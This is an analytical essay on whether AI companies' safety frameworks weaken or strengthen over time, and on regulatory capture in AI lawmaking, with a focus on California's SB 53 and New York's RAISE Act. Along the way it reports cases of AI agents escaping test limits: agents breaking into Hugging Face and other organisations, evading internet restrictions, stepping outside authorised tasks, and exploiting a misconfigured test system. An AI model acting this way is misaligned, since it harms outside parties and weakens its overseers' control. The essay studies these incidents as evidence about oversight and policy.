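These companies resolved doubts in their own favor each time, as one would expect if the people interpreting the rule want to ship the product. In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices* (2025), Sam Coggins and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from the framework's text alone. They sorted its provisions by what each one demanded, encouraged, discouraged or allowed, and found that the framework calls for OpenAI to evaluate only a small minority of known AI risks and lets the chief executive release systems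 with very dangerous capabilities.

Their method is useful because it examines what a company's rules permit, whatever the company intends. For the same reason, it can't predict what the company will do. A year later, OpenAI held back a model that would have earned it money, although nobody outside the company could have forced it to.

Laws that require companies to follow their own frameworks may encourage them to promise less. Just before such a law took effect in California, Anthropic published a separate, less detailed framework to comply with it, and kept its detailed promises in its voluntary policy. Gallagher treats this as a way to minimise legal duties. It may also be ordinary legal caution, but either way the law requires Anthropic to follow only the compliance framework, which is vague.

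### What OpenAI changed after July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face's systems during a test of their hacking abilities. Anthropic then disclosed, according to Anadolu Agency, that its models had broken into three outside organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April. Barkett and colleagues would ask whether the companies treated these events as failures or as acceptable side effects of testing.

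OpenAI treated the attack as a failure. In August, it paused some training and announced that it would rewrite the Preparedness Framework. *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* (Kanchwala) links both steps to the attack and to OpenAI's finding that its Astra system might have reached a critical level of hacking ability. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's new monitoring added about 20% to its computing costs. OpenAI could have spent less if it only wanted to look careful. On 26 August, it published its own report on the incident, and METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, published independent reports.

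OpenAI restarted its largest planned training run on 28 August and began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. On 20 September, an agent in another training run got past restrictions on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India. OpenAI then paused the rest of its training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press linked that pause to incidents from the summer instead, so coders might disagree about which event prompted it, but they would agree that the trigger was evidence about safety.

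The second escape suggests that OpenAI had learned too little from the first, or had restarted before applying the lesson. Its next response was more specific, and each measure corresponded to something that had gone wrong. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, OpenAI wrote that developers should train frontier models without live internet access. It had rebuilt its research systems to put several separate barriers between a model and the internet, and it had teams of its strongest models continually trying to get through them. It had also begun to monitor every internal use of its models that involved tools.

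OpenAI was also still holding back GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, had reported in September that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised tasks in internal tests. If OpenAI had come to see that behaviour as normal, it would probably have released the model with a warning.

OpenAI now also requires safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to internal use and another before public release. This comes close to the burden of proof that Barkett and colleagues recommend.

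The people who judge the safety case still work for OpenAI or sit on its foundation's board. OpenAI writes that its internal advisory group "may" review the decisions, so the company keeps some choice about when the group does so. A safety case could fail as NASA's launch reviews did if the people writing it can decide which evidence to leave out.

### Evaluators inside the company

The incidents also changed the debate about outside testing. Companies had usually given evaluators a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research, an evaluation company, argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo said evaluators would have to see an AI developer's monitoring, its internal uses of the model and its reaction to odd behaviour.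 Apollo hopes to be hired for this work, but it is right about when the incident arose.

In September, Anthropic committed to giving evaluators employee-like access, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match it. This is the kind of competition that Amodei describes. Anthropic began giving this access to a team from METR in October, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Anthropic wrote that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially.

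Six METR employees received offices, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings about its risks, incidents or practices. It can require narrow redactions, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing what it covers.

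Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, was reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August report and needed the company's approval to publish. CNA also carried a Reuters report that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Anthropic reportedly became more flexible during the talks.

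METR's first big result from this arrangement was its November finding about the speed-up at Anthropic. Just before selling shares to the public, Anthropic let METR publish a conclusion that alarmed many people, which is good evidence that METR had some independence. But Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, by a writer who works for OpenAI, reports that some researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind doubted the finding, partly because Anthropic had removed so much of the data.

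Six people may also be too few. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs points out that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners. Six people would spend most of their time keeping up with a leading AI company's internal documents.

A harder problem is that embedded evaluators could gradually come to treat the people they assess as colleagues. They share an office with them and would lose valuable access if the relationship broke down. METR has an advantage over the FAA, which grew too close to Boeing, because METR can publish its doubts without having to withdraw its own approval. But Anthropic chose its evaluator and made the arrangement voluntarily, while a regulator's inspectors would not need the company's permission.

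### Anthropic's slowdown and its shareholders

Anthropic went further in late November. It delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and had recently paused the general release of new frontier models, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. It moved staff to security work and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. It also promised to wait 14 days after training each record-breaking model before using it to improve later models.

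Amodei said that no incident had caused the delay, but it did follow other evidence. Anthropic had told prospective investors that it might "imminently" meet its policy's definition of dramatically faster progress attributable to AI, and METR then reported the speed-up. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written Swedish summary of a *Financial Times* report, adds that Anthropic had activated part of its policy. If that is right, a threshold still affected the company's actions after version 3.0 removed the pledge to pause.

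The six-week delay was probably expensive. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in its most recent quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*, and the delay lasted almost a quarter of that time. The company had also committed to spending at least $417 billion on computing regardless of its sales, and it warned investors that its safety measures could make it slower than less constrained competitors.

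The 14-day wait is a much smaller concession. Amodei himself recommended that the law require 60 to 90 days for the whole industry. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, was almost speechless at how short the 14-day wait was. He assumed, for the sake of argument, that six more generations of models would separate the start of recursive self-improvement from a dangerous level of capability. The waits would then add up to 12 weeks.

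The larger doubt is whether these measures will last. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, Amodei presented them as experiments, without committing to them permanently. He also argued that voluntary rules are not enough because one company that breaks them could endanger everyone. Institutional learning requires lasting change, so even a costly experiment does not qualify yet.

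Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, so it now answers to public shareholders as well as its own staff. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, asks whether the people with the authority to pause a release would keep that authority after a missed revenue target. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, worries that the listing will push the company to develop AI more aggressively, as reported in IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's $1.7 Trillion IPO Draws Protest Over 'Terrifying' Prospect of AI*. The delay came less than two weeks after the listing, while the share price was wavering, so this pressure did not immediately prevent it. But Anthropic had just raised a great deal of money, so it could best afford a delay at that time.

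### Had companies absorbed earlier incidents?

Companies might have prevented the larger incidents if they had learned from smaller ones. One near miss was already public by September 2024, when OpenAI reported that its o1-preview model had encountered a broken exercise during a hacking test. The model found a misconfigured part of the test system and used it to get the answer in a way nobody had intended. OpenAI described the behaviour as benign and within the range of tasks it expected from such models, but added that it showed elements of power-seeking.

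OpenAI deserves credit for publishing this, but it described the event in the way that made people less cautious in the near-miss experiments. The model left the exercise because the exercise was broken, and it did no harm. The event also showed that a model under test would use whatever it could reach to get a result, and that OpenAI could leave something within reach by mistake. Two years later, far more capable agents did much the same on a larger scale and reached another company's systems.

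The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex might be another missed chance. In February 2026, OpenAI decided that a model with strong hacking skills did not need safeguards against misalignment unless it could also work independently for long periods. Five months later, agents with strong hacking skills went beyond their task and carried out an attack. The two events may be connected, but nothing shows that a stricter reading of the rules would have prevented the attack. The agents were running in a test during development, which the safeguards might not have covered.

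At Anthropic, the earliest of the three break-ins dated from April, but the company disclosed them only after the attack on Hugging Face. The delay points to a monitoring problem if nobody had noticed the break-ins, or to normalization if somebody had noticed and considered them minor. In August, Anthropic wrote that it had halted outside cyber tests and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. The dates suggest that Anthropic needed a rival's public failure before it dealt with its own, although they don't establish why.

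Better evidence would have to come from people who worked at the companies. Barkett and colleagues propose placing the accounts of departing employees on the same timeline as framework revisions and competitive events. Several people who left AI companies between 2024 and 2026 described standards slipping as release after release passed without visible harm. If people from different teams independently dated a change in practice to the same month, their agreement would be hard to dismiss as personal resentment.

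### Which changes fit which explanation

OpenAI's restrictions on internet access during training look most like institutional learning. They followed a known failure and address its cause, even though they are expensive and inconvenient. The decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra also looks like learning, though both changes are only months old. The thresholds that Anthropic and Google DeepMind added in 2025 are weaker examples because the companies gave up so little when they adopted them.

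Clauses about rivals have spread among companies' safety rules, which fits normalization. So does xAI's decision to exempt a coding model from a limit it had published a week earlier. Anthropic's rules clearly eroded when it narrowed its security standard in May 2025, though the burden of complying with the old standard seems to explain the change better than habit or pressure from a rival. Anthropic's decision to drop its pledge to pause was also erosion, and the company named competition as a reason.

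Version 3.0 as a whole fits both explanations, because Anthropic weakened its commitments on handling dangerous models but improved its public disclosures. OpenAI's 2025 framework also fits both, because it simplified a system that had been hard to apply and let OpenAI take rivals' behaviour into account. Embedded evaluators could provide real oversight or become comfortable partners of the companies they evaluate. Anthropic delayed its next model after new evidence emerged, but protesters, investors and legislators were also watching at the time.

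The sequence fits the shock view fairly well. Before July 2026, no AI incident had frightened the public very much. Most of the loosening came before then, and most of the costly tightening came in the five months after. The smooth rise in capabilities over the previous two years had produced no comparable tightening. If the shock view is right, the restrictions on training will come under pressure after a year without another attack, especially if a competitor trains its models with internet access and gets better results.

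## Does time favour the regulator or the regulated industry?

A company can drop its own restrictions after a quiet year, but it would need a legislature's help to repeal a law. Optimists expect AI laws to become easier to write and enforce as officials gain experience, while pessimists expect the industry's influence to grow faster than that experience. Most theories of regulatory capture explain why industries win, but only some predict that industries win more over time.

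### Five firms and a hundred million people

Suppose a safety rule would cost five firms $200 million each and give 100 million people a benefit worth $20 each. The firms would lose $1 billion and the public would gain $2 billion, a net gain of $1 billion. Yet each firm would pay up to $200 million to stop the rule, while no citizen would pay more than $20 to save it, and for most people just reading the rule would take more than $20 worth of time.

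The public could outbid the firms if everyone paid, but each citizen gets the benefit whether or not she pays, and her own $20 would not change the result. Each firm is also tempted to let the others pay, but there are only five, so they would soon notice who had not contributed. If defeating the rule cost $300 million, any two of them could cover it and still gain more than they spent.

The economist George Stigler, in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), argued that this kind of imbalance explains much of what regulators do. As ProMarket (2021) notes, he drew on Mancur Olson's theory of collective action, which Coffee later applied to banks. Voters also rarely decide on a single rule, because they elect representatives who decide hundreds of matters at once. Stigler concluded that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit.

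Stigler's claim that industries acquire regulation "as a rule" was too strong. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out that businesses often fight costly rules and lose, as many did when the consumer and environmental movements won new regulation. They add that Stigler hardly distinguished legislators from agency staff, whose incentives differ, and that some officials believe in their agency's mission.

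His theory also includes little about time. If the industry and its harms both grew tenfold, each firm in the example would pay up to $2 billion and each citizen up to $200. The ratio would still be ten million to one, but some people who would not join a campaign for $20 might join one for $200. Growth could therefore help the public, and pessimists need a further reason to think capture increases with time.

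### Why influence might build up

The political scientist Marver Bernstein described the life cycle of a regulatory agency in *Regulating Business by Independent Commission* (1955). Public anger about some abuse builds until the legislature creates a regulator. The young agency is zealous but inexperienced, and the firms resist it. As it matures, the public loses interest and the agency hears mainly from the firms, so it comes to value good relations with them. In old age, it mostly protects the industry it was supposed to control.

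In 1892, the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to try to abolish the Interstate Commerce Commission, the railways' regulator. Olney expected the commission to increasingly take the railways' view as it aged. Scholars have often cited his letter as evidence of capture. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, object that it shows only what one lawyer with a stake in the matter predicted, not what the commission did.

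Olson argued in *The Rise and Decline of Nations* (1982) that stable societies accumulate interest groups, because such groups are hard to start but seldom dissolve. He thought this helped to explain why West Germany and Japan, where dictatorship and defeat had destroyed many of these groups, grew faster than Britain after the Second World War. On this view, ten calm years would let AI companies build trade associations, friendly think tanks and contacts in government.

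But Olson also argued that small groups organise first and large ones catch up later, so the small groups' advantage shrinks over time but never disappears. An industry may therefore be furthest ahead of the public in its early years. This part of his theory supports the optimists, because fast progress would leave the public less time to organise.

Officials can also come to share an industry's outlook without anyone offering them a favour. They meet the same industry representatives every week, respect their abilities and perhaps hope to work with them one day. The law professor James Kwak calls this cultural capture, and officials may not notice it happening. It should strengthen the longer the same people deal with one another, so an agency could limit it by rotating its staff.

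An agency that cannot test a model itself has to rely on the company both to run the tests and to explain the results. Barkett and colleagues think this dependence is deepening in AI, but it does not deepen automatically with time. An agency that hires 20 engineers a year and loses 15 of them to industry will have 25 more after five years, but if it loses all 20, it will have gained none and will keep losing what they learned. Raising pay so that more engineers stay could therefore help the agency more than a few extra years would.

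American airlines lost their regulatory protection after decades, which fits poorly with the life-cycle theory. Stigler noted that the Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed a single new major airline since its creation in 1938. By Bernstein's account, the board should have kept protecting the established airlines in its old age. Instead, Congress opened the industry to competition in 1978 and later abolished the board. Trucking, telecommunications and natural gas went through similar changes around the same time.

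### When strict rules serve the industry

Congress had to remove regulation to end the airlines' protection. Stigler thought firms would often want regulation because it can keep out rivals. A cash subsidy attracts new firms, which then take a share of it, but a limit on entry keeps them out. He estimated that quotas on imported oil cost Americans at least $5 billion a year in higher prices, although $2.5 billion in cash would have been worth as much to the industry.

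If an AI law required $50 million of tests before each release, a company with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it on each model, while a start-up with $20 million could not afford to release anything. The large company might support the law because it feared accidents, competition from start-ups, or both. Capture can therefore produce rules that are too strict as well as too weak.

A heavier burden on small firms does not show that large firms arranged it, though. *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (Conversable Economist, 2022) reports Sam Peltzman's observation that even rules with net benefits can weaken competition, because large companies can bear the fixed costs of drug approval or the Dodd-Frank banking rules much more easily than small ones.

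Firms may also come to like a rule after they have paid to comply with it. The economist W. Kip Viscusi wrote in 1992 that large textile firms no longer wanted to change the federal limits on cotton dust in factories. He presumed that the cost of compliance now kept newcomers out. Carpenter and Moss reply that a rule can also last because laws are hard to change or the public supports it. If Viscusi was right, a safety rule might become easier to keep in place after its first few years.

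Stigler recommended inferring a law's real purpose from who benefits, but his own data show how this can mislead. In the early 1930s, states where rail freight travelled shorter distances set stricter weight limits on trucks. Stigler thought railways had obtained these limits because trucks competed with them mainly on short trips. Carrigan and Coglianese note that these states may have been more densely populated, so heavy trucks would have put more people at risk.

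### A learning regulator that looks captured

The political scientist Daniel Carpenter (2004), in *Protection without Capture*, used a mathematical model to test Stigler's inference. He imagined a drug regulator that does no firm any favours, and asked whether established firms would still do better. The model works as follows:

1. **A firm submits a drug.** The regulator does not know how dangerous it is. It starts with an average guess, and the variance *s* measures its uncertainty.
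2. **The regulator watches the trials.** The harm it has seen by time *t* is *X*(*t*) = *μt* + *σz*(*t*). The drug's true danger, *μ*, adds to the total steadily, while chance, the second term, pushes the total up or down.
3. **It updates its estimate.** Its uncertainty falls to *S*(*t*) = 1 / (1/*s* + *t*/*σ*²), so it learns more from longer trials and less from noisy ones.
4. **It weighs approval against delay.** Approval pleases patients, especially if they are numerous, well organised and without another treatment. But a dangerous drug would damage the regulator's reputation for protecting the public, and a recall would not repair it.
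5. **It approves the drug when its estimate of the danger falls below a limit.** The limit is strict at first, because waiting will teach the regulator a lot. It relaxes as the uncertainty falls.

Carpenter then supposes that some firms make safer drugs than others, so each drug also teaches the regulator about the firm that made it. For example, the uncertainty about a new firm's drug might be 2 units, 1 from the drug and 1 from the firm. Once the regulator has approved nine drugs from a firm, its uncertainty about the firm falls to 1 / (1 + 9) = 0.1, so its uncertainty about the firm's tenth drug starts at 1.1. If *σ*² is 1 and *t* is in years, a new firm needs about five months of trials to bring the uncertainty about its drug down to 1.1.

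The established firm therefore gets quicker decisions on average, without any favouritism from the regulator. Within limits, this is true even if the firm's safety record is worse than average, because the regulator knows better what to expect from it.

The first drug for a disease has a separate advantage. Suppose it cures 60% of 100,000 patients, and the cured patients stop pressing for new treatments. A second drug that cures 90% would help only 36,000 of the 40,000 who remain. Fewer people would demand it, so the regulator would take longer to review the better drug.

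Large firms' shorter approval times could reflect either capture or the regulator's familiarity with those firms. Carpenter suggests ways to distinguish the two. If large firms have no advantage over smaller firms with the same number of past submissions, familiarity is the better explanation. Carpenter also expects the advantage of being first to depend on how well patients are organised, whereas under capture theory it would depend on how well producers are organised.

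The model shows that a neutral regulator could produce this pattern, but it doesn't show that any actual regulator is neutral. Carpenter also finds that both explanations can be true at once, since a firm with political influence gains even more from being first. He assumes that the agency forgets nothing, although real agencies lose knowledge when staff leave.

For AI, the most doubtful assumption is that a firm's contribution to danger stays the same from one product to the next. If it changes, a regulator could learn honestly from experience and still develop the misplaced confidence that NASA's managers had in the shuttle.

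### What it takes to show capture

The Tobin Project's *Preventing Capture* reports that policymakers kept asking how to protect new financial agencies from the banks while Congress was designing those agencies after the 2008 crisis. Carpenter and the historian David Moss edited a book in response and found that people often allege capture on thin evidence, then propose abolishing the regulator.

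Carpenter and Moss think anyone claiming capture needs to do three things to be convincing. The first is to define what the public interest requires, specifically enough that someone could show the definition to be wrong. The second is to show that policy moved away from that and towards what the industry wanted. The third is to show that the industry intended the change and did enough to have plausibly caused a good part of it, because a motive alone doesn't prove capture.

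Even the Civil Aeronautics Board, which they consider probably the closest American case to meeting this standard, does not clearly meet the last part. They accept that such a high standard may lead scholars to miss some real capture, but they think false diagnoses are far more common. The standard seems right for deciding whether to accuse a particular agency, but it is too demanding for deciding whether to take precautions, because firms can influence officials in private and leave little evidence.

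Carpenter and Moss also argue that capture comes in degrees. If lobbying in the earlier example halved each firm's cost to $100 million and reduced each citizen's benefit to $12, the rule's net benefit would fall from $1 billion to $700 million. This is weak capture, because the public is still better off than with no rule. If the benefit fell to $4 a person, the rule's costs would exceed its benefits by $100 million. This is strong capture, and the public would be better off with no rule or a completely new one.

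They call it "corrosive capture" when an industry gets rules weakened or left unenforced. They suggest this might happen through preemption, as when two federal banking regulators decided in the 1990s and early 2000s that state mortgage laws did not apply to the banks they supervised. Deregulation would be an odd remedy for corrosive capture, since the industry wanted weaker rules.

### What two studies of AI policy counted

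Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, asking what capture would look like in the United States, which companies were influencing policy, and how. The experts mainly feared that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation or regulation that overemphasised some goals. They seem to have worried more about corrosive capture than about Stigler's barriers to entry.

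| Channel of influence | Interviews that mentioned it (of 17) |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting (shaping which issues officials consider) | 15 |
| Advocacy | 13 |
| Academic capture (influence over researchers) | 10 |
| Information management (influence over what officials know) | 9 |
| Cultural capture through status | 7 |
| Media capture | 7 |

These numbers show which channels the experts had in mind, not how often companies used each one or whether it worked. Agenda-setting may come first because it is the most common or the easiest to see. The study also cannot show whether influence was growing, because it reports a single round of interviews.

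Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, searched 100 news articles for 27 mechanisms of capture, from lobbying and political donations to exaggerating what AI can do. The researchers based the list on earlier studies and on more than ten months of weekly meetings in which seven experts discussed articles about AI regulation.

The researchers picked 25 of the articles at random from 100 that the experts had collected. The other 75 were Reuters reports from three periods around international AI summits: October 2023 to February 2024, April to June 2024, and January to March 2025. To choose these, the researchers started with more than 24,000 search results, kept only Reuters stories, filtered them by words in the title and by relevance, and sampled from the remaining 181.

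Two people labelled each article independently. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles, agreed on at least one for another 44, and had no label in common for 35. They then discussed their differences and dropped any label they could not agree on. The final count was 249 instances, with at least one in every article except 11 of the Reuters reports.

So much initial disagreement suggests that the categories are hard to apply. One report said that the French AI company Mistral had partnered with a German defence firm to build closer ties with the German government. One reader labelled this economic coercion of a government and the other did not. They eventually dropped the label and limited the category to explicit threats. Discussion can correct mistakes like this, but a different pair of readers might have settled on different labels.

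The results also depended heavily on the choice of articles. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles from the experts' collection but only 3% of the Reuters reports. For officials moving between government and industry, the figures were 24% and 5%. We can't estimate how common lobbying is from either set.

A more basic problem is that an instance need not involve capture. Lobbying against a rule would count even if it failed. So would a report that a company had ignored copyright law, although breaking a law is different from getting it changed. Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs, and that their results cannot link the mechanisms to what regulators did. They still conclude that policymakers should treat capture as an emergency, which may be correct, but their counts do not establish it.

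The Reuters reports contained an average of about two mechanisms each in the first two periods and about three in the third. This does not necessarily mean that capture grew by half in a year. The periods covered different political events, and Reuters may have written longer articles or become more interested in corporate influence. The average also depends on how reporters divide up the news. If a company lobbies officials, makes a political donation and hires a former minister, Reuters could cover these in three articles with one mechanism each or in a single article with three.

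Measuring whether capture grew would require a different kind of study. Researchers could choose a sample of proposed AI rules before the outcomes were known, so that the sample included rules the industry failed to stop. For each rule, they would state what the public interest required, record what companies asked for, and compare the draft with the final text. They would repeat this for several years. Spending by AI super PACs, the political groups that now campaign on the industry's behalf, would measure companies' effort but not their success.

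If companies' success rate rose from 5 of 20 requested changes in one year to 10 of 20 three years later, they might have gained power or learned to make more reasonable requests. To tell which, the researchers would have to judge whether each change made the rule better or worse for the public, and they would be most likely to disagree about that judgment.

### Defences against capture

Legislators can protect an agency without first proving that anyone has captured it. One way is to pay an advocate to represent the public. In the example of the five firms, a tax of five cents a person would raise $5 million, enough for the advocate to read every draft, hire engineers and object on the record. The firms could spend far more, but officials would no longer hear only from them.

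The book Carpenter and Moss edited has chapters on consumer advocates, the courts and the White House office that reviews new regulations. Each could check an agency that had grown too close to its industry, but could also help that industry. Firms can afford better lawyers than most citizens' groups can, and a White House review can delay a good rule as easily as a bad one.

Wei and colleagues recommend building technical expertise in government and civil society, and funding AI research and policy work independently of the industry. They also recommend stricter ethics rules, more openness about contacts with companies, and more access for civil society. Expertise seems the most important of these for AI, since an official who cannot assess a company's claim gains little from knowing when the company made it. Ethics rules can even conflict with expertise, because a long ban on working for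 AI companies would reduce the temptation to please a future employer but might also deter the engineers an agency most needs.

Birhane and colleagues put more faith in outside pressure. They recommend lawsuits, investigative journalism, independent audits and organised labour, and point to proposals from tobacco control for binding rules on how officials deal with the industry. This pressure could continue even if the agency were captured. But journalists and campaigners also turn to other issues when one goes quiet, which is when Bernstein expected agencies to drift.

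An advocate with a permanent budget would be less exposed to that problem. If Olson was right that large groups organise late, the public needs an advocate most in an industry's early years. Legislators might also find it easier to create the office then, before the companies have much reason to oppose it.

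## What lobbying and lawmaking on AI show so far

Since 2023, legislators in the United States and Europe have been writing rules for advanced AI while the companies those rules would bind have grown much richer. If the industry gains the advantage over time, the rules should have weakened. If governments learn, the rules should have tightened as evidence came in. If the shock view is right, they should have changed mainly after a frightening event.

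American states had no laws on the safety of the most capable AI models in 2023 and now have several, so the rules are stronger on paper. But the laws in California and New York require less than the bills their legislators first wrote. This weakening could be capture if the industry's influence caused it. It is not erosion as the first section defines it, because the stricter versions never applied to anyone.

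### California's second attempt

California's first bill on frontier models, the most capable ones, was SB 1047, by state senator Scott Wiener. It would have required developers to write safety plans, be able to shut a model down, pay for yearly outside audits and withhold any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic asked for amendments, got some of them, and concluded that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it singled out large and expensive models whether or not people used them for anything risky.

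Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice, and Wiener introduced a second bill, SB 53, which became law a year after the veto. It requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework and to report serious incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns. It does not require audits or ban the release of dangerous models.

California's passage of SB 53 looks partly like learning, because the state consulted experts before it legislated. But the experts had also recommended outside audits, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, and legislators left these out. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that the bill had changed significantly at the request of AI developers. The shock view explains little here, since California passed a law, though a mild one, without a preceding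 AI disaster.

Two other California bills concerned auditors. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have let the state designate independent bodies to certify AI models, and AB 1405 would have made AI auditors register with the state. Neither bill would have required developers to hire an auditor.

### What New York removed and added

New York's RAISE Act shows in more detail what a bill can lose before it becomes law. Assemblymember Alex Bores introduced the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) in March 2025. The legislature passed a version in June, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on the understanding that legislators would amend it. The table compares the bill Bores introduced with the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the text that replaced it in March 2026.

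| | March 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main companies covered | Over $100 million spent on computing to train frontier models | Over $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Dangerous models | No deployment if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No ban; the company must follow its own published framework |
| Outside audit | Every year, with a published report | None; the company must disclose how far outside evaluators took part |
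| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours, or 24 if there is an imminent risk to life |
| Risks from the company's own use of its models | No separate report | Confidential summary, normally every three months |
| Employees who report dangers | Protected | Not covered |
| Maximum fine | 5% of training compute cost, then 15% | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Who oversees it | Attorney general | Attorney general and a new state office |

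The RAISE Act's fines shrank the most. Under the original bill, a company that had spent $1 billion on computing to train its models could have faced a $50 million fine for a first violation. The version that passed in June 2025 capped that fine at $10 million, and the amendment cut the cap to $1 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. For a company that just meets the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue, and for the leading developers it is a far smaller share.

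The original bill's ban on dangerous deployment would also have covered models that a company only ran internally, because it defined "deploy" to include a developer's own use of a model, apart from training and testing. The final law counts only access by outsiders as deployment, but it requires regular reports on internal use.

The change in what counts as a reportable incident may matter as much as the missing audit. Under the first version, a developer had to report a model that acted without a user's request if this clearly showed an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. The final law counts a loss of control only when it causes death or injury. It also counts a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, if this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside tests designed to provoke such behaviour. The attack on Hugging Face injured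 nobody, so a similar event would probably have been reportable under the first version but might not be under the final law. Airlines failed to learn from near misses that showed no clear signs of danger, and the final law requires few reports of such events.

### Was this capture?

The industry wanted a weaker law in New York. *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety* (Ha, 2025) reports that Hochul proposed her changes to the bill after technology companies had lobbied. According to Route Fifty, she opened negotiations with a text almost identical to California's law, and legislators then won back a few stricter provisions. These included the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, whereas California allows 15 days for most incidents, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).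 If companies had already weakened the California bill, they benefited again when New York copied much of it.

By Carpenter and Moss's standard, the evidence of capture is suggestive but incomplete. The California experts' report gives an independent view of the public interest on audits, and the law moved away from it, but nothing here proves that lobbying caused the change. Legislators had already removed the protections for employees in an earlier amendment. Hochul also had another reason to match California's law, because on 11 December 2025, eight days before she signed, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* (Gluck, 2026) describes the amendments as bringing the two laws closer together, which makes it harder to complain that every state has different rules.

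The amendment also added provisions that could help the state learn. The new office can recommend changes to the law, and large developers must register with it and pay its costs. If a developer materially changes its framework, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. These justifications would help anyone trying to tell whether companies revise their frameworks in response to evidence or to competitors, although a company can choose which reason to give.

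This looks like weak capture at most, since New Yorkers are better off with the final law than with none. The state senate approved the amendment 58 to 1, according to PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828* (2026), but the vote is weak evidence of what legislators would have preferred, because they had already agreed to Hochul's changes in return for her signature.

### States under federal pressure

In Executive Order 14365 of December 2025, Trump also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, as Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, points out in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). But an order can still make such laws more expensive to pass and defend.

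Colorado cut back its AI rules the most. Its 2024 AI Act required companies to guard against discrimination when AI helped decide who got a job, a loan or a home. The legislature postponed the start from February to June 2026. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department then sued, and on 14 May, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that mainly requires companies to notify people. Butler's group said the new law removed many important safety and testing requirements. No public evidence showed that the risk of discrimination had fallen, so this resembles erosion, although the original duties never took effect. Polis had expressed doubts about the act when he signed it in 2024, so the lawsuits may only have sped up a change he already wanted.

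In Utah, the pressure came from the White House. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, proposed that large AI developers publish safety plans and report incidents. A House committee approved his bill without dissent. On 12 February 2026, the White House told the Utah Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which it called "unfixable". The bill died in the Senate. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that Fiefia then ran for the state senate against a sitting member of his own party and won 69.5% of the vote. He plans to bring the bill back.

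Other states resisted. Connecticut's governor, Ned Lamont, signed a broad AI law although the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which represents technology companies, had asked him to veto it. Illinois legislators passed SB 315 in May 2026 with the annual audits that California and New York had left out of their 2025 laws. States copy from one another, so a provision that fails in one can succeed in another. This supports the optimists' view that institutions learn from repeated attempts.

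States introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131, or about 12%, according to the CCIA. This count doesn't settle whether the industry was losing, because it covers every kind of AI law. A state that passed ten laws on fake images might still have no rules for frontier models.

### Europe starts one part of its law and delays another

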